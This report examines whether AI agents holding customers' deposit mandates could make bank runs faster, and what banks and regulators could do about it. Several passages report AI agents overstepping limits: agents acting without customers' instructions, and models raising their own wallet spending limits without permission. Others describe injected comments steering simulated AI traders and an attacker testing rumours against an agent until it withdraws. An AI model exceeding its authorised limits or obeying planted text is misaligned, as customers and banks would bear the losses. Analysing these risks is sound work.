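Rajan and Ruaño used language models to imitate human depositors, not to test deposit agents. They simulated three banks, based on Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a sound regional bank, with 50 depositors each. In each round, which represented about four hours, they used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to decide whether each depositor withdrew or stayed. The model could also write a post for that depositor's contacts to read in the next round. They based the connections between depositors on Twitter data from March 2023.

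The reported withdrawal rates in the full simulation were 81.3 percent for uninsured depositors and 34.5 percent for insured ones. These figures probably include requests that the banks never paid, since each bank could pay out at most 10 percent of its deposits in a round. They cannot be the shares of money that left, because the three banks lost only 30, 40 and 6 percent of their deposits. The gap between the two groups is therefore more informative than either number, and it fits the evidence from real banks that insurance reduces withdrawals without stopping them.

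Rajan and Ruaño also ran 4,900 simulations, 20 for each of 245 combinations of settings, to see when trouble at Silicon Valley Bank would spread. Their spillover rate measures how strongly bad news about that bank raises fear about others. First Republic survived in most simulations when the rate was below about 0.10 and failed in most when it was higher. A small change in how readily people connect one bank's trouble with another's could thus have a large effect on whether the trouble spreads.

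Links between the banks reinforced each other. First Republic failed in 20 percent of simulations when the only link was customers with accounts at both banks, and in 5 percent when the only link was the network of posts. It failed in 65 percent when both links were active, and in 85 percent when news spillovers were added at a rate of 0.30. A popular deposit agent could supply all of these links at once, since its customers would have accounts at many banks and it would read the same news for all of them.

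But the jump near 0.10 is weak evidence about language models. Rajan and Ruaño found it in nearly the same place when they replaced the model with a simple formula for fear. They also built in much of the herding by telling the simulated depositors that they were more likely to withdraw if their contacts were worried or if many people had withdrawn in the previous round. They told uninsured depositors that they would probably lose "most or all" of their money in a failure, although the simulated Silicon Valley Bank could have repaid about 93 percent of deposits by selling all its assets at the assumed fire-sale prices.

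The order in which the banks failed is also weak evidence, because Rajan and Ruaño scripted Silicon Valley Bank's decline and made the regional bank 80 percent less exposed than First Republic to Silicon Valley Bank's bad news.

The comparison with economic theory contains errors and should be set aside. It treats 0.93 as less than 0.926, and it predicts that nearly everyone will withdraw from a bank whose value is far above the cut-off for withdrawing, even though the theory predicts the opposite.

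They compared GPT-4.1 mini with people in a laboratory experiment on bank runs. Both became more likely to withdraw early when the bank was very fragile, but the model's choices varied less than people's. The lower variation was one of their smaller findings, but it may matter more for deposit agents. Some human depositors are stubborn, confused or unusually calm, which slows a run down, and copies of one model may include fewer depositors like that.

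### Steady traders and shared mistakes

Researchers have studied herding more often in simulated stock markets, where language models have sometimes herded less than people. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve study, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic experiments on herding in investment decisions. The AI traders relied mostly on their private information and followed the market less than human traders had. But when Hansen and Lee explicitly told the AI traders to maximize profit, they could be led to herd, because copying others is sometimes the most profitable choice.

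In a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Haoyang Liu asked what would count as private information outside the laboratory, given that almost everything an AI can read is public. A deposit agent has some private information, such as its customer's balance, whether insurance covers it and when her rent is due, but none of this helps it assess whether the bank is sound. These details would make agents act differently from one another only if the agents took them into account.

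Older language models also behaved calmly in the trading game described in *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025). People playing this game tend to produce bubbles, in which prices rise far above an asset's true value and then crash. When every trader in a market was the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, the price stayed close to the true value. The models' strategies varied less than people's, so the stable prices depended on the shared strategy being a good one.

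Mixing models does not guarantee stability. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market where predictions of a higher price push the price up. When all the traders used the same model, five of the models produced bubbles and the other ten never did. They then ran a market with six different models 50 times. Bubbles formed in about half of the runs, although only two of the six models had produced bubbles on their own.

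The steadier models had changed their behaviour in response to the others. In a separate test, Saxena and colleagues placed one such model among five traders that followed price trends. Traders earned more when their price forecasts were more accurate. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash both began by predicting the asset's true value, but switched to following the trend after earning less than they could have. Gemini 3 Flash anticipated the others' forecasts, earned more than they did and made the price swings larger. A deposit agent could likewise leave a bank it judged sound once it detected others leaving.

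Instructions can change the outcome even when the model stays the same. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, made bubbles larger or smaller by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged habits such as chasing rising prices. This suggests that the default instructions a company writes for its deposit agent could matter as much as its choice of model, and that the company could reduce herding without building a new model.

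Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how far different models make the same errors. They gave seven models 64 trading situations and removed the part of each decision that a model's usual response to mispricing could explain. They then compared what was left. If the leftover parts have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average across N agents is:

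(1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as more agents join, but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and 0.010 for an unlimited number of models, so averaging over many models removed only about half the variance.

More capable models had more similar leftovers, while two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies. If this holds for deposit agents, having several competing suppliers would offer less protection than one might expect. But the evidence is thin. Seven models give 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent tests. The models were also small or fairly old by the standards of late 2026.

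Ross and colleagues also explain why mixing models only partly reduces the correlation between agents. They divide the leftover variance into a part that comes from the model, a part that comes from surroundings all agents share, and a part unique to each agent. If these parts are 3, 5 and 2, two agents on the same model have a correlation of (3 + 5) / 10, or 0.8, and two agents on different models have a correlation of 5 / 10, or 0.5. In their simulation, the main shared influence was that all traders started with the same portfolio and so ran out of cash or shares at about the same time. Identical default triggers could likewise lead deposit agents on different models to withdraw at about the same time.

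Shared behaviour can help or harm, depending on the information the agents act on. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, adding more AI traders brought the price closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then showed every trader eight comments per round, all claiming that the official estimate of this value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only AI traders in the market, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times their level in a market of random traders. The comments also included instructions to act on the lower figure, so some traders may simply have been following those instructions.

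Stock markets have a stabilizing force that banks lack. A trader who sees that a share is too cheap can profit by buying it, which pushes the price back up. A depositor whose agent correctly judges a bank to be sound during a run earns only the usual interest by staying, and may lose money if the run brings the bank down. Good judgement is therefore less likely to stop a run than to correct a share price.

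### False rumours when the reader is an agent

A false rumour can give many agents the same wrong signal at the same moment. So far, research on AI-made rumours has studied people rather than agents. In early 2025, the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper used AI to make fake headlines, websites and social media posts suggesting that money in banks was not safe. Tech Monitor reports that they polled 500 UK residents. After seeing such material, 33.6 percent said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2 percent said they were somewhat likely to. About 80 percent said they were likely to share it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025).

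The two firms estimated that £10 of advertising could move up to £1 million in deposits. That figure is hard to believe, because it is based on what people said they would do, and most depositors are slow to move their money. Still, the Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 countries, warned in late 2024 that people could use generative AI to spread disinformation that sets off bank runs, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs UK study shows* (2025).

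An agent with a standing mandate will probably make a withdrawal if it concludes that one is sensible. Ouyang and Sui found that AI traders acted on their stated expectations much more consistently than human investors do, because the AI traders do not put things off or forget. Agents that monitor the same news feed could also read a false report within seconds of each other, whereas people see an advertisement at different times of day.

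On the other hand, an agent can check a rumour faster than a person can. It could look for a statement from the regulator, read the bank's latest accounts and compare the customer's balance with the insurance limit. For most households, the last check should be enough to show that their deposits are fully insured.

Checking a rumour is less reliable for uninsured customers. The UK material included fake websites, and an agent that counts matching reports could mistake ten copies of one lie for ten sources. Posts can also cast doubt on the evidence against a rumour, as the comments in Ross and colleagues' experiment did. A post might say that a bank's published accounts are out of date and hide recent losses. The accounts often would be out of date, since many banks publish them only every three months.

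An attacker trying to start a run could also open an account with a popular agent and test thousands of versions of a rumour until one made it withdraw. Nobody can test rumours this way on a bank's human customers. If most customers' agents used the same model and default settings, a rumour that made the attacker's agent withdraw would probably have the same effect on many of them.

In the past, some banks answered rumours by bringing in cash for customers to see. An agent would not notice the cash. It would need to receive a denial that it could confirm came from the bank or its regulator before it sent the customer's money elsewhere.

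## What slows an agent's withdrawal today, and what authorities can do in that time

As of December 2026, moving a customer's money out of a bank is harder for an agent than deciding to withdraw it. The best-known consumer agents can pay for shopping, but the largest US banks are trying to keep them out of customers' accounts, and most households can send only a limited amount each day. These obstacles could prevent a bank failure if they delay withdrawals long enough for the bank to borrow or for the authorities to step in.

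### What consumer agents can do with money

OpenAI and Meta launched personal agents in September 2026. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, each have their own computer and run continuously in the apps a customer connects. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), customers define what a Dot can do on its own and can add Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before a Dot acts.

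In November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for US Pro subscribers, which lets its Dots AI agents make purchases using a payment token instead of the customer's card number. The customer still reviews the items and the total, chooses the card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint scan, according to Chandra Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). OpenAI expects customers to delegate more over time. ChatGPT users can also connect bank accounts through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks, and ask questions about their spending, bills and debts, according to an OpenAI help page.

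Meta's agent, Muse, pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, according to International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026). Within days of Muse's launch, shares of JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo fell by more than 3 percent because investors worried that it would help customers find cheaper providers, not that it would lead to bank runs.

Some agents already have standing permission to manage small amounts of money. The brokerage Robinhood offers accounts in which an agent can trade without asking each time. The money sits in a separate account, and the customer sets hard spending limits and can shut the agent off with one tap, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Cryptocurrency companies have gone further. Charles (2026) reports in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your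 Bank Account Without Permission* that AI programs have made more than 138 million transactions through x402, a payment system from the crypto exchange Coinbase.

| Arrangement | What the agent can do | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with accounts connected through Plaid | Read balances and answer questions | No payment to approve |
| Dots with ChatGPT Wallet | Buy things by card | The customer, each time |
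| Robinhood's agentic accounts | Trade with money set aside for the agent | The customer, in advance |
| Any agent with the customer's bank password | Whatever the customer can do online | Depends on the customer and the bank |

A shopping wallet is poorly suited to moving savings to another bank because card payments go to merchants. Only an agent with the customer's password comes close to the kind of deposit-managing agent that the warnings describe.

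Many people now have an AI agent. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is about one person in 40. On December 2 OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). But having a Muse account doesn't mean letting the agent manage your savings. Even if every Muse user had done so, the delegated share at a typical bank would be only a few percent, though it could be much higher at a bank whose customers are mostly young technology workers.

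### Agents that log in as the customer

In October 2026, Axios reported that major US banks were detecting unauthorised AI agents inside customers' accounts (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). In most cases the customer had given the agent permission and a password, but most banks' rules require people to log in themselves. Some banks had also found agents phoning their call centres or apparently acting without the customer's instructions.

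Mills relied on unnamed sources and gave no number of accounts. A spokesperson for Morgan Stanley, one of the banks in the story, said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. Barr then supported the story in his November speech, saying that major banks "now report finding AI agents attempting to take actions" in retail accounts. He did not name the banks, and his secondhand remark does not show how common the problem is. Neither Mills nor Charles describes a case of an agent moving a customer's savings to another bank.

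Banks have reacted quickly to outside AI agents. Morgan Stanley began to block them, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restricted them. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on October 13 that the bank would limit access "because you don't want rogue agents and there could be thousands of them". The banks are worried about security, unauthorised transactions and who has to pay for a mistaken payment, according to International Business Times UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (2026). Any slowing of bank runs would be a side effect of these restrictions.

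Most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it. With read-only access, an agent can see a customer's balance but cannot send money. However, if the agent can also see the account and routing numbers, it could ask a second bank to collect the money through ACH, with the customer's authority. The transfer would take a day or two.

A bank also cannot block agents it does not recognise. Chris Ward, who runs enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, told a conference that he had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank's systems would notice them. According to American Banker, software that uses a customer's phone, internet address and login looks like the customer to the bank. Meena Athinathan of the consulting firm Cognizant said at the same event that a bank has to confirm the identities of both the customer and the agent, that the agent has permission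 to act, and that the customer intended the particular action.

Dots may be easier to spot than Ward's agents. Each Dot has its own computer, so its requests probably reach the bank from OpenAI's servers and not from the customer's phone. Blocking should therefore work best against the most popular agents, which are also the ones most likely to cause herding. But banks may not keep blocking agents. Bank executives told Mills that customers will want to use them and that banks will have to compromise.

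### How well the other obstacles would hold

The hurdles Crosman reported will almost certainly stop agents from emptying banks of all their deposits any time soon, but agents could cause a failure by moving far less. The example bank with a tipping share of 35 percent would be in trouble long before it lost all its deposits. The hurdles also differ considerably in strength.

Login checks are a strong obstacle if the customer has to take part. Many banks send a code by text message, which an agent with access to the customer's messages could read, but the agent can't supply her fingerprint. If a bank demands a new fingerprint for every large transfer, a standing mandate is useless for those transfers, because the money can't move until the customer wakes up and touches her phone. If the bank demands one only for a new recipient, the customer can approve her second account months ahead, and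 the agent can then send money to it at any time.

Opening that second account is a weaker obstacle. As Krogstrup and colleagues warned, identity rules may not stop a tool that already has the customer's documents. The new bank may still take a day to approve the application, or limit how much a new customer can deposit. Either would slow an agent that started looking for a new bank during the run, but not one that had already split the customer's savings among several banks to keep the money insured.

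Fraud checks can slow an agent's withdrawal. Banks' software often stops payments that empty an account overnight into a new account elsewhere, because they look like theft. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay a payment by up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. During a run, though, a bank would have thousands of alerts and too few staff to call everyone. It would also know that most of the payments were genuine. A bank would be misusing its fraud powers if it delayed payments to keep customers who feared it would fail.

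Businesses face fewer of these obstacles. Ward pointed out that corporate treasury software already moves money through direct connections to banks, with limited and recorded authority. An AI agent added to such a system would not have to impersonate anyone. Since businesses also accounted for most of the runs in March 2023, the first fast run by agents could well come from company accounts.

### Payment limits and opening hours

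Instant payment systems move money between banks in seconds, at any hour. Their operators have recently raised or removed the limits on a single payment.

| System | Largest single payment | Nights and weekends |
|---|---|---|
| FedNow (US, run by the Federal Reserve) | $10 million since November 2025 | Yes |
| RTP (US, run by The Clearing House, which large banks own) | $10 million since February 2025 | Yes |
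| Faster Payments (UK) | £1 million | Yes |
| SEPA instant transfers (euro area) | No fixed limit since October 2025 | Yes |
| Same-day ACH (US) | $1 million | No |

FedNow and RTP, the two US instant payment systems, previously capped payments at $1 million, and the euro-area cap was €100,000. EU law now also requires banks in the euro area to let customers send instant payments, which must arrive within ten seconds. In the United States, many banks have joined FedNow or RTP only to receive money, so their customers cannot use these systems to move their deposits out.

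Few households come near these limits, because their banks set lower ones. A US bank typically lets a household send a few thousand dollars a day through Zelle, the banks' shared app for paying other people. UK banks set limits below £1 million, and customers in the euro area can choose a personal limit. To send more, a household has to use a wire, which usually involves a fee and more checks.

These limits protect a bank only if the agent cannot change them. Charles reports that nine out of ten AI models raised their own spending limits on cryptocurrency wallets from the company Circle without human permission. A limit that a bank enforces on its own computers is harder to get around, but if the bank lets customers raise it in the app, an agent with the customer's password could raise it too.

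### How much could leave in an hour

A rough calculation shows how much daily limits would slow a run by households. Suppose a bank has 100,000 retail customers and $2 billion in deposits. Argyle and colleagues found that a tenth of credit union members held 70 percent of deposits. If the same is true at this bank, the 10,000 largest depositors have an average of $140,000 each, and the other 90,000 customers average about $6,700.

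The upper bound is the amount customers' agents could withdraw if only the daily limit restricted them. This would require all those customers to have an account elsewhere, the bank to approve every payment, and the payment system to carry them all within the hour. The calculation also uses equal balances for customers within each group. In reality some have less than the limit and others much more, so the true amount would be lower.

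With a limit of $10,000, the richest customers could each send $10,000, or $100 million in total. The others could send all $600 million they have, bringing the total to $700 million, or 35 percent of deposits. The table shows the results for other limits and for two less extreme cases.

| Daily limit per customer | Every customer's agent withdraws | A fifth of customers have agents, and 90% of those agents withdraw | Only the richest tenth withdraw |
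|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| $5,000 | 25% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| $10,000 | 35% | 6.3% | 5% |
| $25,000 | 42.5% | 7.7% | 12.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 18% | 70% |

The last column is the most relevant to a run, because customers with small balances are fully insured and have little reason to leave. With a daily limit of $10,000, the richest tenth could remove only 5 percent of deposits in an hour, compared with 70 percent with no limit. An ordinary daily limit therefore does most to slow the customers with the most reason to leave. Its main weakness is that withdrawals add up over several days. The same customers could take out 35 percent in a week, and if the limit resets at midnight, an agent could use two days' allowance within a few minutes.

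The assumption about payment systems may be too generous for a large bank. RTP carried 343 million payments in 2024, so if five million customers each made one payment in an hour, that would be more than five times its average daily traffic. Average traffic doesn't measure capacity, so the system might cope, but nobody should count on it. The processing limit in Rajan and Ruaño's simulation, 10 percent of deposits every four hours, is close to the pace at which Silicon Valley Bank paid out on March 9, but the table suggests that instant payments could be much faster.

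A bank can also run out of cash before its customers reach their limits. Instant payments between US banks settle in money that the sending bank holds at the Fed. If the example bank starts with cash worth 15 percent of deposits, it can pay out about that much before it has to borrow or sell assets, or its customers' payments will start to fail. Failed payments would stop the outflow, but they would also reveal to the affected customers and to every agent that the bank was out of cash.

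### Liquidity rules assume a month

Since the 2008 crisis, regulators have required large banks to hold enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress. The rule is the liquidity coverage ratio:

liquid assets / net cash outflows expected over 30 days ≥ 100%

Liquid assets are mainly cash at the central bank and government bonds. To estimate the outflows, regulators give each type of deposit an assumed withdrawal rate. Under the US rule, the rate over the 30 days is 3 percent for stable household deposits, which are fully insured and belong to customers who have other business with the bank or use the account for payments. The rate is 10 percent for most other household deposits and 40 percent for uninsured deposits from ordinary companies, unless the company keeps the money there for services such as payroll.

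Suppose a bank has 100 in household deposits, of which 60 are stable. The expected outflow over a month is 60 × 3% + 40 × 10%, or 5.8. If the bank has no other outflows or inflows, it needs only 5.8 in liquid assets to pass. In the calculation above, agents acting for less than a fifth of customers could withdraw 6.3 percent of deposits in an hour under a $10,000 limit, which is more than the liquid assets this bank must hold for the whole month.

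Banks usually hold more than the minimum, and insured customers would mostly stay. But regulators treat deposits as stable partly because customers rarely bother to move them, and an agent could change that. Regulators could assign a higher outflow rate to deposits under standing mandates. If agents controlled 20 of the 100, spread evenly over both types, and the outflow rate for those deposits was 40 percent, the bank would need 12.6 in liquid assets, more than twice as much. To apply such a rate, the bank would have to know which customers had given an agent a mandate, and at present banks often cannot tell.

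Silicon Valley Bank did not have to meet the ratio at all, because regulators had loosened the rules for banks of its size in 2019. The Fed's review estimated that the bank would have fallen about 9 percent short of the full requirement in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. Meeting it would have made the bank somewhat safer, but the requirement was not designed to cover withdrawals of four-fifths of deposits in two days.

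The ratio also doesn't account for how quickly a bank can use its assets to pay depositors. A bank can spend its cash at the Fed immediately, but the money from selling a Treasury bond normally arrives the next business day. *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity* (Ni, 2026) reports that FDIC chair Travis Hill said Silicon Valley Bank had shown that banks cannot always sell securities fast enough to cover outflows. In a run lasting minutes, two banks with the same ratio could fare very differently if one held cash and the other held bonds.

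### Why Silicon Valley Bank could not borrow in time

A bank can raise cash faster by borrowing against its bonds and loans at the Fed's discount window. It must first sign legal agreements and pledge assets as collateral. The Fed then values the collateral and sets a haircut, which is how much less than that value it will lend, to protect itself if the assets turn out to be worth less. Once this is done, the bank can request a loan and get the money the same day, often soon after asking. If the bank starts this process during a run, valuing a portfolio of business loans can take far longer than the run.

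Pledging assets to the Fed in advance can raise the tipping share a lot. Suppose the example bank pledges 40 of its 90 in long-term assets, and the Fed applies a haircut of 25 percent. The bank can then borrow 30 at once. With its 15 in cash, it can meet 45 in withdrawals before it needs a fire sale, and its equity can absorb the fire-sale losses from meeting another 20. The tipping share rises from 35 to 65 percent, if the loan arrives in time and its interest cost is small.

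By March 9, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank had done little of this preparation. It had pledged only a small amount of collateral at the discount window and had not tested its ability to borrow there during 2022. It had relied on loans from the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco, a cooperative lender that held much of its collateral. A custodian bank held other securities. As the withdrawals mounted, Silicon Valley Bank tried to move these assets to the Fed, but transfers between institutions take several steps and have daily deadlines. Fed staff worked with the bank into the night to find more collateral but did not find enough.

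Silicon Valley Bank and the authorities had less than a day to respond to the run, and neither responded in time. Agents would not have changed that result much. They could do more harm at a better prepared bank that needs three hours to arrange a loan and has so far always had that much time, because faster withdrawals could leave it with less.

If Silicon Valley Bank had pledged its assets to the Fed in advance, it could probably have met the first day's withdrawal requests, but it might well have failed on the second day or soon after. The Fed normally lends less than a bond's market value, and the bank's bonds had lost a lot of value.

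### Why regulators prefer to close banks on a Friday

The FDIC usually takes over a failing bank on a Friday evening, sells it over the weekend and reopens its branches under a new owner on Monday. Few payments go through during that time, so the bank's deposits hardly change while buyers study them.

The authorities used weekends heavily in March 2023. US authorities did not find a buyer for Silicon Valley Bank over one weekend, but by Sunday evening they had closed Signature, guaranteed all deposits at both banks and created a programme that lent against bonds at face value. The guarantee alone required two-thirds majorities on the boards of the FDIC and the Fed, and the approval of the Treasury secretary after consulting the president. The Swiss authorities announced the sale of Credit Suisse the following Sunday.

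If a run lasted from 10:00 to 10:40 on a Tuesday morning, officials would have no such pause. They could still close the bank and protect insured customers. The FDIC requires banks with at least two million deposit accounts to be able to work out within 24 hours how much of each customer's money is insured. But officials could not find a buyer or agree on a guarantee for uninsured customers in 40 minutes. The FDIC would probably operate a temporary bank, and uninsured customers would probably face losses or delays. News of this could start runs at other banks.

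Weekends offer less protection than they used to. The instant payment systems FedNow and RTP never close, but Fedwire and the bond market do. At two on a Sunday morning, a bank's customers could send instant payments while the bank couldn't sell bonds or receive a large wire. The bank could switch off outgoing instant payments, but customers would notice. The Fed plans to open Fedwire on Sundays and holidays, but not before 2028, and it would still be closed on Saturdays.

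European authorities have a power better suited to a fast run, because it can create a pause on any day of the week. EU law allows them to suspend most payments by a failing bank until the end of the next business day, and to let depositors withdraw a small amount each day in the meantime. A suspension also frightens customers of similar banks, who may decide to withdraw before their own bank's payments are suspended. Agents could make that decision for them within seconds.

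### Which reforms would still work in minutes

In May 2026, a Bloomberg editorial, *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits*, called on policymakers to stop debating the risks of faster runs and build some guardrails. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would help, but not all of them would do so in a run that lasts only minutes.

| Proposal | What it would change | Use in a run of minutes |
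|---|---|---|
| Count discount-window capacity as liquidity (Hill, June 2026) | Reward banks for arranging loans in advance | High, if the Fed lends automatically and at any hour |
| Real-time data on pledgeable assets (Foster, June 2026) | Show the Fed what it could lend against | High, but only together with a quick decision |
| Rapid access to a failing bank's operational data (Hill, June 2026) | Speed up a sale or orderly closure | Low during the run, useful just afterwards |
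| Higher insurance for business payment accounts (Senate bill, 2025) | Give small firms less reason to run | High, because it works before a run starts |

Hill's idea about the discount window would encourage the preparation that Silicon Valley Bank lacked, but it could also lead banks to hold less cash. If a bank replaced 10 of its 15 in cash with the ability to borrow 10, its total would be the same on paper, but the bank would depend on the Fed being open when the run came.

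Hill acknowledged that the discount window also has a "stigma problem", which remains unsolved. Banks avoid borrowing there because others may take it as a sign of weakness. The Fed publishes the total of such loans every week and the names of the borrowers about two years later, so a run would be over before anyone knew for certain who had borrowed. But people try to guess which banks have borrowed, and agents might too. If agents treated a suspected discount-window loan as a reason to withdraw, banks would put off borrowing for even longer.

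The largest banks already track their assets in real time, but small banks cannot, even through the companies that run their software. Foster therefore wanted a free, open-source system, he told Banking Dive, that any bank could use for accounting, regulatory reports and information for the discount window. Regulators would first have to agree on definitions, because banks that file reports in the same format can still define a troubled mortgage differently. Foster thought programmers using AI coding agents could build a first version in six months to a year. In June he was still asking business groups for their reactions.

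Better data would save the Fed hours of valuation. Officials would still have to decide whether the bank was solvent, since the Fed is supposed to lend only to sound banks, and this was hard to judge at Silicon Valley Bank. The Fed could make this decision in advance by giving each bank a credit line, backed by assets the Fed had already valued, and reviewing the line every month. The bank could then borrow at two on a Sunday morning without waiting for approval. The Fed would risk lending to a bank that had become insolvent since the last review, although the collateral would cover most of any loss.

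Hill wants faster access to operational data so that the FDIC can rely less on long resolution plans written by banks and more on information it can use when a bank fails, according to Sanneh (2026), in *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform*. A buyer who can see a reliable list of loans and deposits on the first evening can make an offer sooner. That might save a sale that would otherwise need a weekend, but the depositors whose agents moved first would already have withdrawn their money.

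The Senate bill would insure up to $10 million in payment accounts that earn no interest, at all but the largest banks. Small companies keep their payroll in such accounts. An agent that considered insurance would have no reason to move this money in a panic. But the bill would also have the drawbacks of broad insurance that Krogstrup and colleagues described.

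## Waiting periods, triggers and limits on amounts

A bank that has pledged its assets in advance may need only a few hours to borrow against them, but a run by agents might not leave it that long. Rules that slow withdrawals could give the bank that time. Barr, who proposed technical limits on agents in November, also wanted both rules and values to bind them, according to 金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026). Five simple rules could serve as such limits, and their effects on the same run differ greatly.

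| Rule | What the agent must do | What the rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling period | Wait a fixed time, such as 24 hours, between deciding to withdraw and sending the money | When the outflow starts |
| Trigger level | Start a withdrawal only when a chosen signal passes a set level, such as a 20 percent fall in the bank's shares | How often agents withdraw, and how many do |
| Daily cap | Send no more than a set share of the original balance each day | How much leaves each day |
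| Randomised timing | Send the money at a random moment within a set window, such as five days | How many agents withdraw at once |
| Insured-balance rule | Withdraw only the money above the insurance limit | How much leaves in total |

Under the insured-balance rule, the agent of a customer with $400,000 at a US bank would withdraw $150,000 and leave the insured $250,000. The agent of a customer with $40,000 would withdraw nothing. By contrast, cooling periods, caps and randomised timing only change when money leaves the bank.

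### The example bank under each rule

The example bank from the models of deposit flight has 100 in deposits, 15 in cash and a tipping share of 35 percent. Its customers' agents want to withdraw 36 at once, and people withdraw 5 a day. After t days, total withdrawals are:

W(t) = 5t + A(t)

A(t) is the amount that agents have sent by time t. The bank reaches its tipping share when W(t) reaches 35, which happens in the first minute without any rule.

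If every agent has the same 24-hour cooling period, people withdraw 5 on the first day and agents withdraw 36 at hour 24, bringing the total to 41. The bank fails a day later than it would have without the cooling period.

If each agent waits its 24 hours and then sends the money at a random moment in the next five days, agents withdraw about 7.2 a day and people another 5. The bank has lost 5 by the start of the second day and loses the other 30 in about two and a half days, so it reaches its tipping share around day 3.5. Stretching the window from five days to ten would delay that point by only one more day, because people keep withdrawing.

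A daily cap of 25 percent of each balance lets agents withdraw 9 percent of the bank's deposits a day. People withdraw another 5 percent, so the bank loses 14 percent a day and reaches its tipping share of 35 percent after 2.5 days. This assumes that agents spread their allowance over the day. If they all use it as soon as it becomes available, the bank reaches its tipping share after 2 days.

Under the insured-balance rule, if insurance covers 60 percent of the money that agents want to withdraw, they take 14.4 instead of 36. The bank can pay this from its cash, and people take another 4.1 days to bring total withdrawals to 35.

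| Rule | Withdrawals before hour 24 | Bank reaches its tipping share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | At once |
| 24-hour cooling period | 5 | Hour 24 |
| 25 percent daily cap | 14 | Day 2.5 |
| 24-hour cooling period, then random release over five days | 5 | Day 3.5 |
| Insured-balance rule | 19.4 | Day 4.1 |
| Insured-balance rule, cooling period and random release | 5 | Day 4.8 |
| No agents at all | 5 | Day 7 |

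The insured-balance rule does best of the single rules, but it would do little at a bank like Silicon Valley Bank. With 94 percent of the money uninsured, agents would still withdraw almost 34 percent in the first minute, and people would take the rest within six hours. The rules on timing matter more at such a bank.

These figures also assume that customers don't react to the queue of waiting withdrawals. If they heard about it and withdrew 10 a day instead of 5, the cooling period and random release together would delay failure until about day 2.5, not day 3.5.

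### Someone has to use the time

A delay helps if the bank can use the time to raise cash. Suppose the example bank has pledged assets that let it borrow 30, which raises its tipping share to 65 percent, and the loan takes six hours to arrive. Without a cooling period, the loan arrives too late. With one, the bank has the money before the agents withdraw their 36 at hour 24, and it would fail only if people kept withdrawing until day 5.8. A bank with nothing to pledge would still fail, a day later. Silicon Valley Bank had a night to look for more collateral and didn't find enough.

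The agent can also use the wait to check the evidence again before it sends the money. If half the agents find that the bank has convincingly denied a rumour and cancel, 18 leaves instead of 36. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) illustrates why this can work, using a simulated stock market in which some traders place faulty orders for a limited period. A trading halt takes up part of that period, so fewer faulty orders reach the market. The halt helps because the error would have ended by itself. Many rumours also end by themselves, but a bank's insolvency does not.

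A bank can use a waiting period only if it knows that withdrawals are coming. If the agent's supplier holds the decision on its own computers for 24 hours, the bank may not know about the withdrawals during that time. The waiting period would be more useful if it started when the bank received the instruction.

### Gates on money market funds

Regulators have already tried something close to a cooling period on money market funds. After investors ran on these funds in 2008, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules in 2014 that mainly affected prime funds, which lend to companies and banks. If the assets a fund could turn into cash within a week fell below 30 percent of its total, its board could charge departing investors up to 2 percent or stop withdrawals for up to ten business days. The SEC intended this stop, called a gate, as a "cooling off" period, according to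 Morgan Lewis' *SEC Adopts Further Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023).

Economists had warned that the threat of a gate could cause a run that would not have happened if investors had stayed free to leave. In *Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs* (2014), Cipriani, Martin, McCabe and Parigi modelled investors who learn that a fund may suffer a loss before they know whether it will. If they can withdraw at any time, they wait to find out. If the fund might close a gate in the meantime, they withdraw while still unsure, because waiting could trap them.

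In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, large investors withdrew about 30 percent of the money in publicly offered institutional prime funds within two weeks. No fund used a gate or a fee. But the 30 percent liquidity threshold probably gave investors a reason to leave, and it led managers to sell less liquid assets at poor prices to stay above it, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2023), a law firm.

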